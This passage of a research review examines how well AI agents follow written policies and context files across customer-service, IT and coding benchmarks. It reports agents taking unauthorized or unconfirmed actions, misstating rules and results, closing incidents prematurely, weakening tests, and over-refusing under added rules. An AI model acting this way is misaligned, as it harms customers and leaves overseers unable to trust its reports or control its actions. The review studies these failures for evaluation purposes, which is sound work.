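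*MANTRA* (2026) turns a written manual into formal checks on the agent's tool calls, such as "this lookup must come before that change", and validates the checks with an automated logic solver. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent never made a tool call that the manual required or that the check used as its reference point. Agents tended to skip the lookup and go straight to the change, and seldom ran the right steps in the wrong order. On the τ²-bench domains, the forbidden tool they used most transfers the customer to a human employee, and they used it when the policy expected them to handle the request themselves.

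Making a change without the required lookup is much more alarming than handing over a case unnecessarily, because it can move money based on a false assumption, while an unnecessary handover takes up staff time. A single compliance rate would count both breaches equally.

In IT operations, the equivalent of a policy is a runbook, which lists the steps for diagnosing and repairing a fault and sets limits on what the agent may touch. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on 20 such tasks, all written by people. Common failures include making repairs that don't last, declaring an incident resolved too early, and taking unauthorized actions. The paper also cites ITBench-AA, a benchmark of enterprise IT tasks by Artificial Analysis and IBM Research, on which frontier models score below 50%. That score does not separate runs where the agent broke a rule from runs where it never found the fault.

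Most IT benchmarks also give the agent one incident at a time, often from recorded data. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps a live system running, lets faults overlap and introduces some of them through the software build process. This is closer to a real shift, where an agent might have to remember a restriction from one incident while working on the next.

### Breaking the policy or failing the task

Cao and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance separately from success. They had GPT-5 read every conversation, along with the policy and the correct solution, and judge whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy. GPT-5 also judged whether the agent stated the policy accurately, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. The last two columns of the table count a run as a success only if it passed τ-bench's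 own check and met all six criteria.

| Agent and domain | Runs passed | Runs with no action against policy | Passed and clean on all six | pass^4, clean runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 91% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 84% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 73% | 27% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 77% | 30% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 50% | 16% | 3% |
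| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 36% | 9% | 2% |

GPT-5 kept to the airline's policy in 84% of runs but passed only 60%, so in at least 24% of runs it failed without breaking the policy. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 passed 68% of runs but obeyed the policy in only 50%, so at least 18% of its runs passed despite a breach. Its pass rate there was higher than Kimi's, but its compliance was clearly worse.

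These rates are per run, and a single forbidden action makes the whole run count as a violation. They are therefore stricter than the per-rule rates that Huang and colleagues reported for coding agents.

An agent can fail a task for a trivial reason without breaching the policy. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes an airline run that τ-bench's failure analysis marked as faulty because the agent called a nonexistent tool named "think", although it had respected every limit in the policy. A breach is harder to notice, because the airline's tools will carry out a well-formed request even when the policy forbids it. *Reason Less, Verify More* studied a cheap model on the airline tasks and found that in 78% of its failures the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error, so an operator who watched only the error log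 would have missed them. The 78% is not a rate of policy breaches, because some of those failures could be permitted changes with a wrong detail.

Deviations affect the result most when they occur in actions that change the database. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each additional deviation of this kind cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline domain and up to 96% in the retail domain.

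On τ²-bench, *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls before they run, stopped 180 calls in the airline domain and 143 in the retail domain because the agent had not obtained the customer's confirmation. It stopped 69 calls for forbidden cancellations and 65 for forbidden returns. These counts can't be turned into rates because they have no denominators, and confirmation rules may simply apply more often. Still, they fit the pattern in *MANTRA*, where agents usually failed by skipping a required step before an otherwise ordinary action.

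An agent can also break a policy it has read and understood because it lacks a fact it needs to apply the policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines cases like this, including a request to send someone documents when the agent's context doesn't show who the recipient is or what the documents are for. The agent needs the missing fact, or something outside the model has to check it, because clearer wording would not help.

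### What a passing score can hide

τ-bench compares final database states, so it usually doesn't count a policy breach that leaves the right final state. For example, an agent that cancels the correct order without first asking the customer leaves the same database as one that asked. Cao and colleagues call such passes corrupt successes, and found that they made up about 27% of GPT-5's passing runs and up to 78% of Mistral's.

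Those percentages cover more than forbidden actions. In the airline domain, actions against the policy made up 35% of the violations in GPT-5's corrupt successes, 30% in Kimi's and 24% in Mistral's. Many of the other violations were false statements, such as citing a rule that doesn't exist or giving the wrong refund amount. A customer who plans around an invented rule is still worse off, but the 78% is not the share of passes that included an unauthorised refund.

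The judge, GPT-5, is another source of doubt, partly because it also graded its own runs. People checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. False alarms were therefore rare, but this check does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models were systematically poor at detecting a related problem, agents wrongly claiming to have completed a task.

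Program checks avoid this problem, but whoever writes them has to decide what each rule means. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a written policy into checks on tool calls, then replays old τ²-bench runs to find calls that the checks would have refused in runs that passed. Most of these calls made a second change after the customer had confirmed once. This breaks the policy if each change needs its own confirmation, but a reasonable person might think one "yes" can cover both.

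Attempted breaches can also go unrecorded in the score. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet asserted that a $200 gift card covered a fare difference of $192 and tried to make the change. The environment rejected the change because the balance was too low, which left the database unchanged, and the task counted as a full success. This affects comparisons between domains because, according to *Reason Less, Verify More*, the shop's tools enforce many of their own preconditions. A good score there is therefore partly due to the software. The airline tasks test adherence to the written policy more directly.

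The newer benchmarks have only partly closed the gap. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains a version of the bank tasks. Most of these tasks still compare the final database with the expected one, and the rest check that the agent performed the required actions.

### The simulated customer and the answer key

An agent that follows the policy perfectly can still fail if the model playing the customer gives a wrong booking number or changes its request for no reason. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise review 194 conversations from the bank, and the reviewers found errors that could prevent success in 4 conversations, about 2%. *SEATauBench* (2026) reports critical errors by the simulated customer in 38 of 150 English airline runs, about 25%.

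The two figures are compatible because the customers were simulated differently. GPT-5.2 played the bank's customers and followed explicit rules at the important points in each conversation, while *SEATauBench* used an older open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, and had another language model judge the errors. The choice of simulator may therefore affect results as much as many of the reported differences between agents. Cao and colleagues also saw the customer model end a conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, which left the agent no chance to carry it out and sometimes produced an accidental success.

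Even a simulator that makes no errors is easier to deal with than most customers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not vary in expertise or use colloquial and ambiguous language. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites τ-Trait, a variant that tests whether agents remain reliable when customers have traits such as impatience.

The answer keys had serious faults. Known problems affect 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, according to the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. Some keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbade it to cancel, or to issue a certificate when the preconditions weren't met, so an agent could pass those tasks only by breaking the policy. Princeton HAL now offers a set of the 26 remaining tasks. In the study by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 failed all four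 attempts at 26% of the airline tasks, and faulty keys may have caused some of those failures.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement says the 2026 release corrects expected actions and ambiguous tasks in all three older domains. Many of the corrections followed an audit by Amazon. For the banking domain, two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked every answer and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. Airline scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable.

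Published scores on the same tasks can differ for reasons unrelated to how well agents follow the policy. Princeton HAL removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's prompt contained examples from the test set. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) found that scores were 3 to 5 points lower under τ²-bench's official setting, which deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, than when the reasoning since the customer's last message was kept.

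## Does compliance fall as instructions and context accumulate?

Developers often notice that an agent follows its rules less as it does more work. The cause may be an increase in the number of rules, the length of the input, or the length of the session. These tend to grow together, since a team that adds forty rules also lengthens the file, and an agent that works for hours fills its context window with code and test output. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but an experiment that lets all three grow can't show which one reduced compliance.

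Compliance clearly falls when many rules apply to the same piece of work, and it often falls over a long session. There is much less evidence that a longer context file does harm by itself.

### The number of rules

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing every word on a list. Each word counts as one instruction, and the list can have up to 500. They tested 20 models from seven providers. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

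Compliance fell in different ways across models as instructions accumulated, according to the literature review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a threshold and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. With a list of 150 to 200 words, models missed late words noticeably more often than early ones. At the highest word counts, the misses were spread evenly across the list.

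These limits are out of date for the strongest models. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first tested three of the original models and got similar curves, which differed by up to about ten points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize added more. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

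Some failures at very high instruction counts had little to do with forgetting. Certain word combinations triggered a safety filter on Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and replied that the report was impractical.

An instruction to include a word is unusually easy to follow, because one mention anywhere in the report satisfies it. An agent has to follow an instruction such as "Use pnpm, never npm" at every installation. Arize acknowledges that its result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

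### From each rule to all of them

A score of 99% on 5,000 words means about 50 words are missing. For a team that needs the agent to follow every rule, the relevant figure is the chance that it breaks none of them. If the agent follows each of n rules independently with probability p, that chance is p^n.

| Compliance with each rule | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
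| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% |

To keep all 20 rules in 95% of sessions, the agent would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

Independence means that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. In practice, violations may well cluster. Suppose the harness fails to load the context file in 2% of sessions, and the agent breaks all 20 rules in those sessions and none in the others. Compliance with each rule is still 98%, but all 20 hold in 98% of sessions instead of the 67% expected under independence. At the other extreme, if no two violations occur in the same session, 40% of sessions contain one violation each and all the rules hold in the remaining 60%.

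So with 98% compliance on each rule, the chance of a session with no violations can be anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending only on how the violations are correlated. With 95% compliance, the range is 0% to 95%. Correlation doesn't change the average number of violations per session, which is 0.4 at 98% compliance and 1 at 95%. It only affects whether they are spread over many sessions or concentrated in a few.

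The formula can also mislead when its input is an average over different rules. An agent that always follows 19 rules and never follows the twentieth, a pattern similar to the one Voria and colleagues found in public repositories, has an average compliance of 95% but no clean sessions.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on realistic prompts. It combined the system prompts of 50 agents, including the commercial products Cursor and Manus, with user requests to make 707 instructions. These averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Depending on the constraint, a program, GPT-4o or both checked whether the model's response met it.

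Of the models tested, o1-mini met the largest share of constraints, 59.8%, and it met every applicable constraint in 26.9% of the instructions. QwQ-32B had the highest rate for whole instructions, 27.2%. If o1-mini had faced 11.9 independent constraints each time, the formula predicts it would have met all of them in 0.2% of the instructions. The actual rate was higher partly because some instructions had fewer constraints, and conditional constraints counted only when their condition applied. But even five independent constraints would give a rate of only about 8%, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain instructions.

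The models in *AGENTIF* date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but their difficulty with conditional instructions may have lasted. o1-mini met 37.5% of conditional constraints, compared with 59.8% of those in plain statements, and Tsuchida and colleagues saw a similar drop for "if" sentences with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. When Qi and colleagues removed the condition from constraints that models had failed, the models succeeded in more than 30% of cases, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition applied.

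### Rules that make each other harder

When rules interfere with one another, multiplying their individual compliance rates also fails to predict how often a model will follow them all. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 wrote Python code under style rules. When the only rule was a limit on line length, they followed it 99% and 97% of the time. When the prompt contained five other style rules, compliance with the line-length limit fell to 20% and 2%.

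Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found signs of interference in newer models. Each model was given 10 to 160 rules for writing short essays. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a paragraph count, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays, out of 160 per cell, that satisfied every rule.

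| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model produced a single perfect essay.

Compounding explains only part of this. If the rules were independent, Sonnet 5's results would imply a compliance rate per rule of 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. If the rate had stayed at 98.6%, about 32% of the essays with 80 rules would have followed every rule, but none did. Compliance also collapses at 80 rules when Eliav counts only the five rules that were in every prompt, so adding other rules must have made those five harder to follow together. Fitting dozens of required words into a fixed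 length may be part of the reason.

These results are compatible with Arize's, though they look much worse, because Eliav used no GPT models, mixed several kinds of rule, and counted an essay as a failure after one mistake. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed, but it has the advantage that a program checked every rule. Kutomanov's review describes how far a language model's judgement can differ from a program's. In *When Instructions Multiply*, with ten instructions, a judge model passed 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21.3%.

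Kutomanov also tried to measure how many rules a model can handle, by having GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text. Each rule swapped one word for another, so the rules couldn't conflict. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text had the highest density of words to replace. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the method is more interesting than the numbers.

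### The length of the input

Most research on long inputs tests whether a model can find a fact. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models answered best when the fact they needed was at the beginning or end of the input, and noticeably worse when it was in between, an effect known as "lost in the middle." Later benchmarks made the search harder. In NoLiMa, for example, the question shared no words with the passage that answered it, and at 32,000 tokens 11 of 13 models were less than half as accurate as on short inputs.

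Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models in 2025 on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. According to Eliav's summary, no model retrieved information reliably across its full advertised context window. Developers often call this decline in reliability on long inputs "context rot", but some use the same phrase for outdated instruction files.

Current models do better, though the limit hasn't disappeared. Eliav generated a reference book about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked models for details such as the name of a star. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models recalled at least 98% of the facts. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and on how the text was formatted:

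- Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 82% to 87% at 128,000 tokens in three formats, but 38% in plain text.
- Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 85% to 97% at 256,000 tokens and 67% to 87% at 512,000.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled at least 90% at both of those lengths.

Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so differences of a few points mean little. Models also declined to answer more often as the input grew. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's incorrect answers on the longest Markdown text were claims that there was not enough information.

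It's unclear how well these results carry over to rules. A question about a star names the thing to look for, but a request to add a date library doesn't mention package managers, so the model has to apply the pnpm rule without a reminder. That should make rules easier to miss than facts. But harnesses load the main context file near the start of the input, where Liu and colleagues found good recall.

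### The length of the session

Studies of long conversations test rules directly, but many add rules as the conversation goes on. Kutomanov's review covers two such studies. In Multi-IF, which adds a requirement at the second and third turns, o1-preview's compliance fell from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. In MMMT-IF, where up to six requirements build up over 20 turns, average compliance across three models fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models could often follow the rules but had trouble finding them in the conversation.

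SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in the same review, comes closer to isolating the effect of session length. Over 50 turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% when several rules applied from the start. A language model judged compliance, so the size of these drops is less certain than their direction.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session of up to 25 turns. At the second turn, the agent read a file with three formatting requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. Of the other three models with results for individual rules,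 two showed the same pattern, and Gemma 4 31B followed almost every rule throughout.

The contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. Failures rose with the number of tokens but not with the number of turns. However, many of the longer contexts were longer because Gamage had added descriptions of 20 cloud tools. When Gamage replaced these with neutral descriptions of similar length in two models, 62% to 100% of the added failures disappeared. For those two models at least, the content of the extra text seems to have mattered more than its length.

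The evidence does not yet show that prohibitions generally fade faster than requirements. Kutomanov's review describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving a demanding second task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, and compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell most. The prohibition in Gamage's study may have faded faster because each response left an example of the required text in the conversation for the model to copy, while avoiding bullet points left nothing to copy. Gamage also took the main scores from a detailed report on the incident, a type of document that models often fill with bullet points.

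Coding agents show similar behaviour, including the decline that McMillan found within sessions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that instructions in the system prompt consistently lost influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. An agent told to run the tests after every edit might stop doing so, even though the instruction was still in its context. The harness described in the paper sends a short reminder when it detects such a situation, rather than repeating the whole prompt every few turns. Gamage found that repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not yet collapsed.

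### What compaction removes

Compaction shortens the context and sometimes helps agents complete tasks. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 bug-fixing tasks, with and without compaction. In long sessions, compaction raised the share of tasks solved by 12.3 percentage points (p = 0.043). The evidence is fairly weak because the developers were testing their own system and added 40 tasks after the first result. The gain also disappeared under a tight time limit.

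An agent can solve more tasks and still lose the rules. Wang and colleagues found that summarisers kept an average of 17% of rules given in conversation, but retention varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, the best summariser they tested, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of session. For constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, no summariser kept more than 28.6%.

Rules survived compaction more often when there was less context to summarise. In one set of agent sessions, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the context grew towards 100,000. Compacting early might protect rules, but it also means compacting more often. If a rule had an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

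Asking the summariser to watch for constraints helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary multi-turn chats. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate step that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to the finished summary. This step kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three of their main scenarios, and models then chose the compliant action in 93.4% to 96.3% of multiple-choice tests. Claude Code and Codex already reload the root context file, so the extra step would mostly protect rules that a user adds during the session.

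### Why a 500-line file made no difference

McMillan found no detectable effect when CLAUDE.md grew from 25 to 500 lines. The other studies varied different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict this one.

| Study | What grew | Range | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | Text around one rule | 25 to 500 lines | Functions with the marker |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Words to include | 10 to 500 | Share of words present |
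| Eliav, first experiment | Rules for one essay | 10 to 160 | Essays that met every rule |
| Eliav, second experiment | Reference text | 2,000 to 512,000 tokens | Facts recalled |
| Gamage | Turns and tool descriptions | 5 to 25 turns, up to about 35,000 tokens | Compliance with formatting rules |

McMillan's longest file was 500 lines, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens at 10 to 20 tokens per line. The models in Eliav's study recalled nearly everything at 64,000 tokens, so a large effect from a file this short would have been surprising. The agent's own work probably added more text to the context than the file did.

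McMillan based the filler on the topics of real context files but scored only the marker rule, so the experiment can't show whether the agent became worse at following anything else in the longer file. A single marker comment also doesn't compete with other requirements the way a word limit competes with 75 required or banned words.

The experiment was less able to detect an effect of file length than effects of the other features McMillan varied. It had at least a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points, but a 70% chance of detecting one of 10 points. It is good evidence that ordinary padding doesn't greatly reduce compliance with one clear rule, but it doesn't show what happens when a file has a hundred rules that all apply to the same edit.

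### Advice on file length

Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md below 200 lines. Its documentation says in one place that longer files "reduce adherence" and in another that they "may reduce" it, but cites no test for either claim. McMillan's results don't support a drop in adherence at 200 lines.

The advice could still be useful if longer files usually contain more rules, but the number of lines is a poor substitute for the number of rules. Even the number of rules overstates the load, because most rules in a context file don't apply at the same time. For example, rules on database migrations don't apply when an agent edits a stylesheet. Eliav's experiment suggests that the number of rules that apply to a single task is a better measure, and that dozens of them are a reason for caution.

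Qi and colleagues recommend avoiding very long instructions, since no model fully satisfied more than a tiny share of those above 6,000 words. But they sorted existing prompts by length instead of adding filler to them, so the longest ones may have had more or harder constraints. Arize, by contrast, tells developers that long skill files are now practical, but its evidence comes only from keywords.

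Cutting an architecture overview from CLAUDE.md saves tokens, but McMillan's experiment gives little reason to expect better compliance with the remaining rules. Cutting rules that compete with each other is more promising.

Anthropic also says that organized sections are easier for Claude to follow than dense paragraphs. In Eliav's experiment, writing 40 or 80 rules as prose instead of plain lines changed compliance by less than one percentage point for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance fell by 18 points when 40 rules were written as prose, and in many of those cases its reply contained fragments of reasoning about the rules instead of an essay. Headings may still help the people who maintain the file.

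Long instruction files are sometimes cut off before the agent sees all the rules. Claude Code loads a root CLAUDE.md in full up to 4 MiB, but it cuts off long files in subfolders and long rules files that load on demand. The limit is 40,000 characters with a 200,000-token context window and at least 150,000 characters with a million-token window. Claude receives the beginning of the file and a note to read the rest, so it sees the later rules only if it follows the note.

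### Loading only the relevant rules

A team with many rules can have the harness load each one only when it is relevant. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a rules file to a file pattern so that, for example, rules on database migrations load only when Claude reads or edits a migration. This reduces the number of rules in the context without deleting any.

The trigger can then fail too, as it can for context files in subfolders. The rule is missing until Claude opens a matching file, and it is missing again after each compaction. Skills depend even more on the model, because it has to recognise that a skill is relevant. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely open policy files unprompted, which is a reason for caution about skills, although a skill's description is already in the context.

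*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested a system of this kind. Dai and Wang derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Each rule specifies when it applies, what not to do, what to do instead and any exceptions. One tells the agent to fix the code when a test fails rather than weaken the test. A main skill sorts the rules into five groups by type of work. Before using a tool, the agent picks the relevant group and loads the detailed rules it needs. The system gives only written guidance and doesn't block any action.

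The researchers ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times without the rules and three times with them. Each task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as an action outside the task's scope or a made-up result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of tasks the agent completed successfully rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

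Part of the improvement in behaviour came from the agents doing less. Dai and Wang say the main drawback of their rules is excessive refusal. If no run counted as both abnormal and successful, the share of runs that were neither rose from about 9% to 38%. All the runs used one repository and a fairly small model, and the traps make the tasks unlike ordinary work.

The comparison shows that these 15 rules helped, but not whether loading them selectively helped. Testing that would need a third set of runs in which the agent had all 15 in its context from the start. With so few rules, selective loading might make little difference.

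## Does guidance make the agent's work better or cheaper?

In experiments so far, context files have made little measurable difference to how many tasks coding agents solve. Their effect on cost and speed is less settled. In the largest experiment, the files raised costs by about a fifth, while in a smaller one the agent finished sooner and generated fewer tokens with a file. These experiments measured success by whether the work passed tests, so they don't show how much a file helps with rules that tests don't check.

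### Task success with and without a file

The largest experiment is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai. It used two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 issues from 11 popular Python projects, and the agent must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. None of these projects has a context file written by its developers, so the researchers built a second set, CTXBench, from 12 less popular Python repositories that have one. They narrowed 5,694 pull requests down to 138 tasks. Language models wrote the task descriptions and most of the tests. For 25 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, so the researchers loosened them by hand.

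Four agents attempted each task once without a context file and once with a model-generated one. Many harnesses have a command, often called `/init`, that tells the agent to study the repository and write this file. On CTXBench, the agents also attempted each task with the developers' own file. The table shows the share of CTXBench tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
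|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

On average, generated files lowered the success rate by 2 points on CTXBench and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, or about three more solved tasks per agent. None of these changes is statistically significant.

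The changes for individual agents are larger. Claude Code's success rate fell 8 points with a generated file, and Qwen Code's rose 8 points with the developers' file. But each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the direction of the change differs between agents, so one agent's result isn't enough to choose a file for that agent.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, made the stronger claim that context files "tend to reduce" success. The introduction gave average changes of −3% for generated files and +4% for developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues also wrote on their lab's web page that files "generally reduce" success. The revised paper withdraws this claim. It describes the effects of both kinds of file as marginal and not statistically significant, and concludes that context files don't improve performance.

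Many summaries repeat the older version. Vaughan (2026), in *Do Context Files Actually Help?*, gives the 3% and 4% figures and says that generated files hurt. Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, also presents a drop of 2% to 3% as established. The revised results are still a reason not to expect much from a generated file, but they don't show that it does harm.

In a much smaller experiment, Khatri (2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*) also found no clear change in success. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent attempted its tasks without any context, with the project's full AGENTS.md in its input, and with wiki pages it could open when needed. There were three attempts per task in each condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

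| Agent | No context | Full AGENTS.md | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Claude Code's apparent gain is one run out of 45. The wiki had roughly 10 times as many words as AGENTS.md in one of the three repositories and roughly 18 times as many in another, but the success rate still didn't rise.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri estimates that any effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but acknowledges that the experiment was too small to establish those limits. The limits look tight mainly because the agents solved most tasks either every time or never, whatever context they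 had.

### Why the files rarely changed the outcome

Recordings of the sessions in the ETH Zurich study suggest that the agents did not ignore the context files, which could have explained a lack of effect. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05.

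Part of this gap may come from the repositories, since a project whose file mentions uv probably relies on it. But agents also used uv and the projects' own tools more with a file than without one. They ran more tests and searched and read more files. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with a developers' file than without one, which Gloaguen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the extra instructions made the task harder.

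Much of the text in context files is meant to help the agent navigate the codebase. Eight of the 12 developers' files in CTXBench had an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the generated files except those by GPT-5.1 mini. To test whether these overviews worked, the researchers counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or changed a file that the real fix had modified. No agent got there meaningfully faster with a context file. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer, because it ran several commands to find the context file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the input.

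Generated files may fail to help because they mostly repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. To test this, the researchers generated the files and then deleted all other documentation from the CTXBench repositories, including the docs folders and example code. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test because of the cost. A generated file may therefore be worth having in a project with no documentation, which might explain why some developers report clear improvements after adding one.

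Generating better files may also be hard. GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder did slightly better on SWE-bench Lite with files generated by stronger models, but slightly worse on CTXBench. Removing the overview, tools or testing section from the generated files had no significant effect on GPT-5.2's success.

Khatri's second explanation is that agents fail because they lack skill, while a context file can only supply facts. Khatri bases this on four tasks in which the agent's code failed between one and four tests. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, a cloud library had to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri reran two of the four tasks, 36 times in total, and neither AGENTS.md nor the wiki turned a failure into a success. On the token task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts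 with no context, one with AGENTS.md and none with the wiki.

Written guidance might still help with tasks like these. An instruction to refresh the token in advance might well have prevented that failure. But it belongs in the task description, because nobody writing a general file for the project would know that the next task needed it.

### Cost and time

Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. Gloaguen and colleagues report that developers' files raised it by at most 19%, but that figure matches the average across the four agents, and GPT-5.2's cost per task rose by 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54. The agents also took about two to four more steps per task with a file. The increases in cost and steps are statistically significant, unlike the changes in success.

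Most of the extra cost seems to come from carrying out the file's instructions. Removing the testing section from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. File length had no clear relation to cost, so reading the file was probably a small part of the cost.

A higher cost per task can still be worth paying if the agent solves more tasks. With the developers' file, GPT-5.2's cost per solved task rose from about $0.58 to $0.79. Qwen3-30B-Coder's stayed at about $0.28 because it solved enough additional tasks to offset the higher cost, though the increase in solved tasks may be due to chance.

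In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found savings instead. They had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate 124 pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each pull request changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. A language model wrote the task descriptions from the original changes.

| Median per task | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
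|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% |

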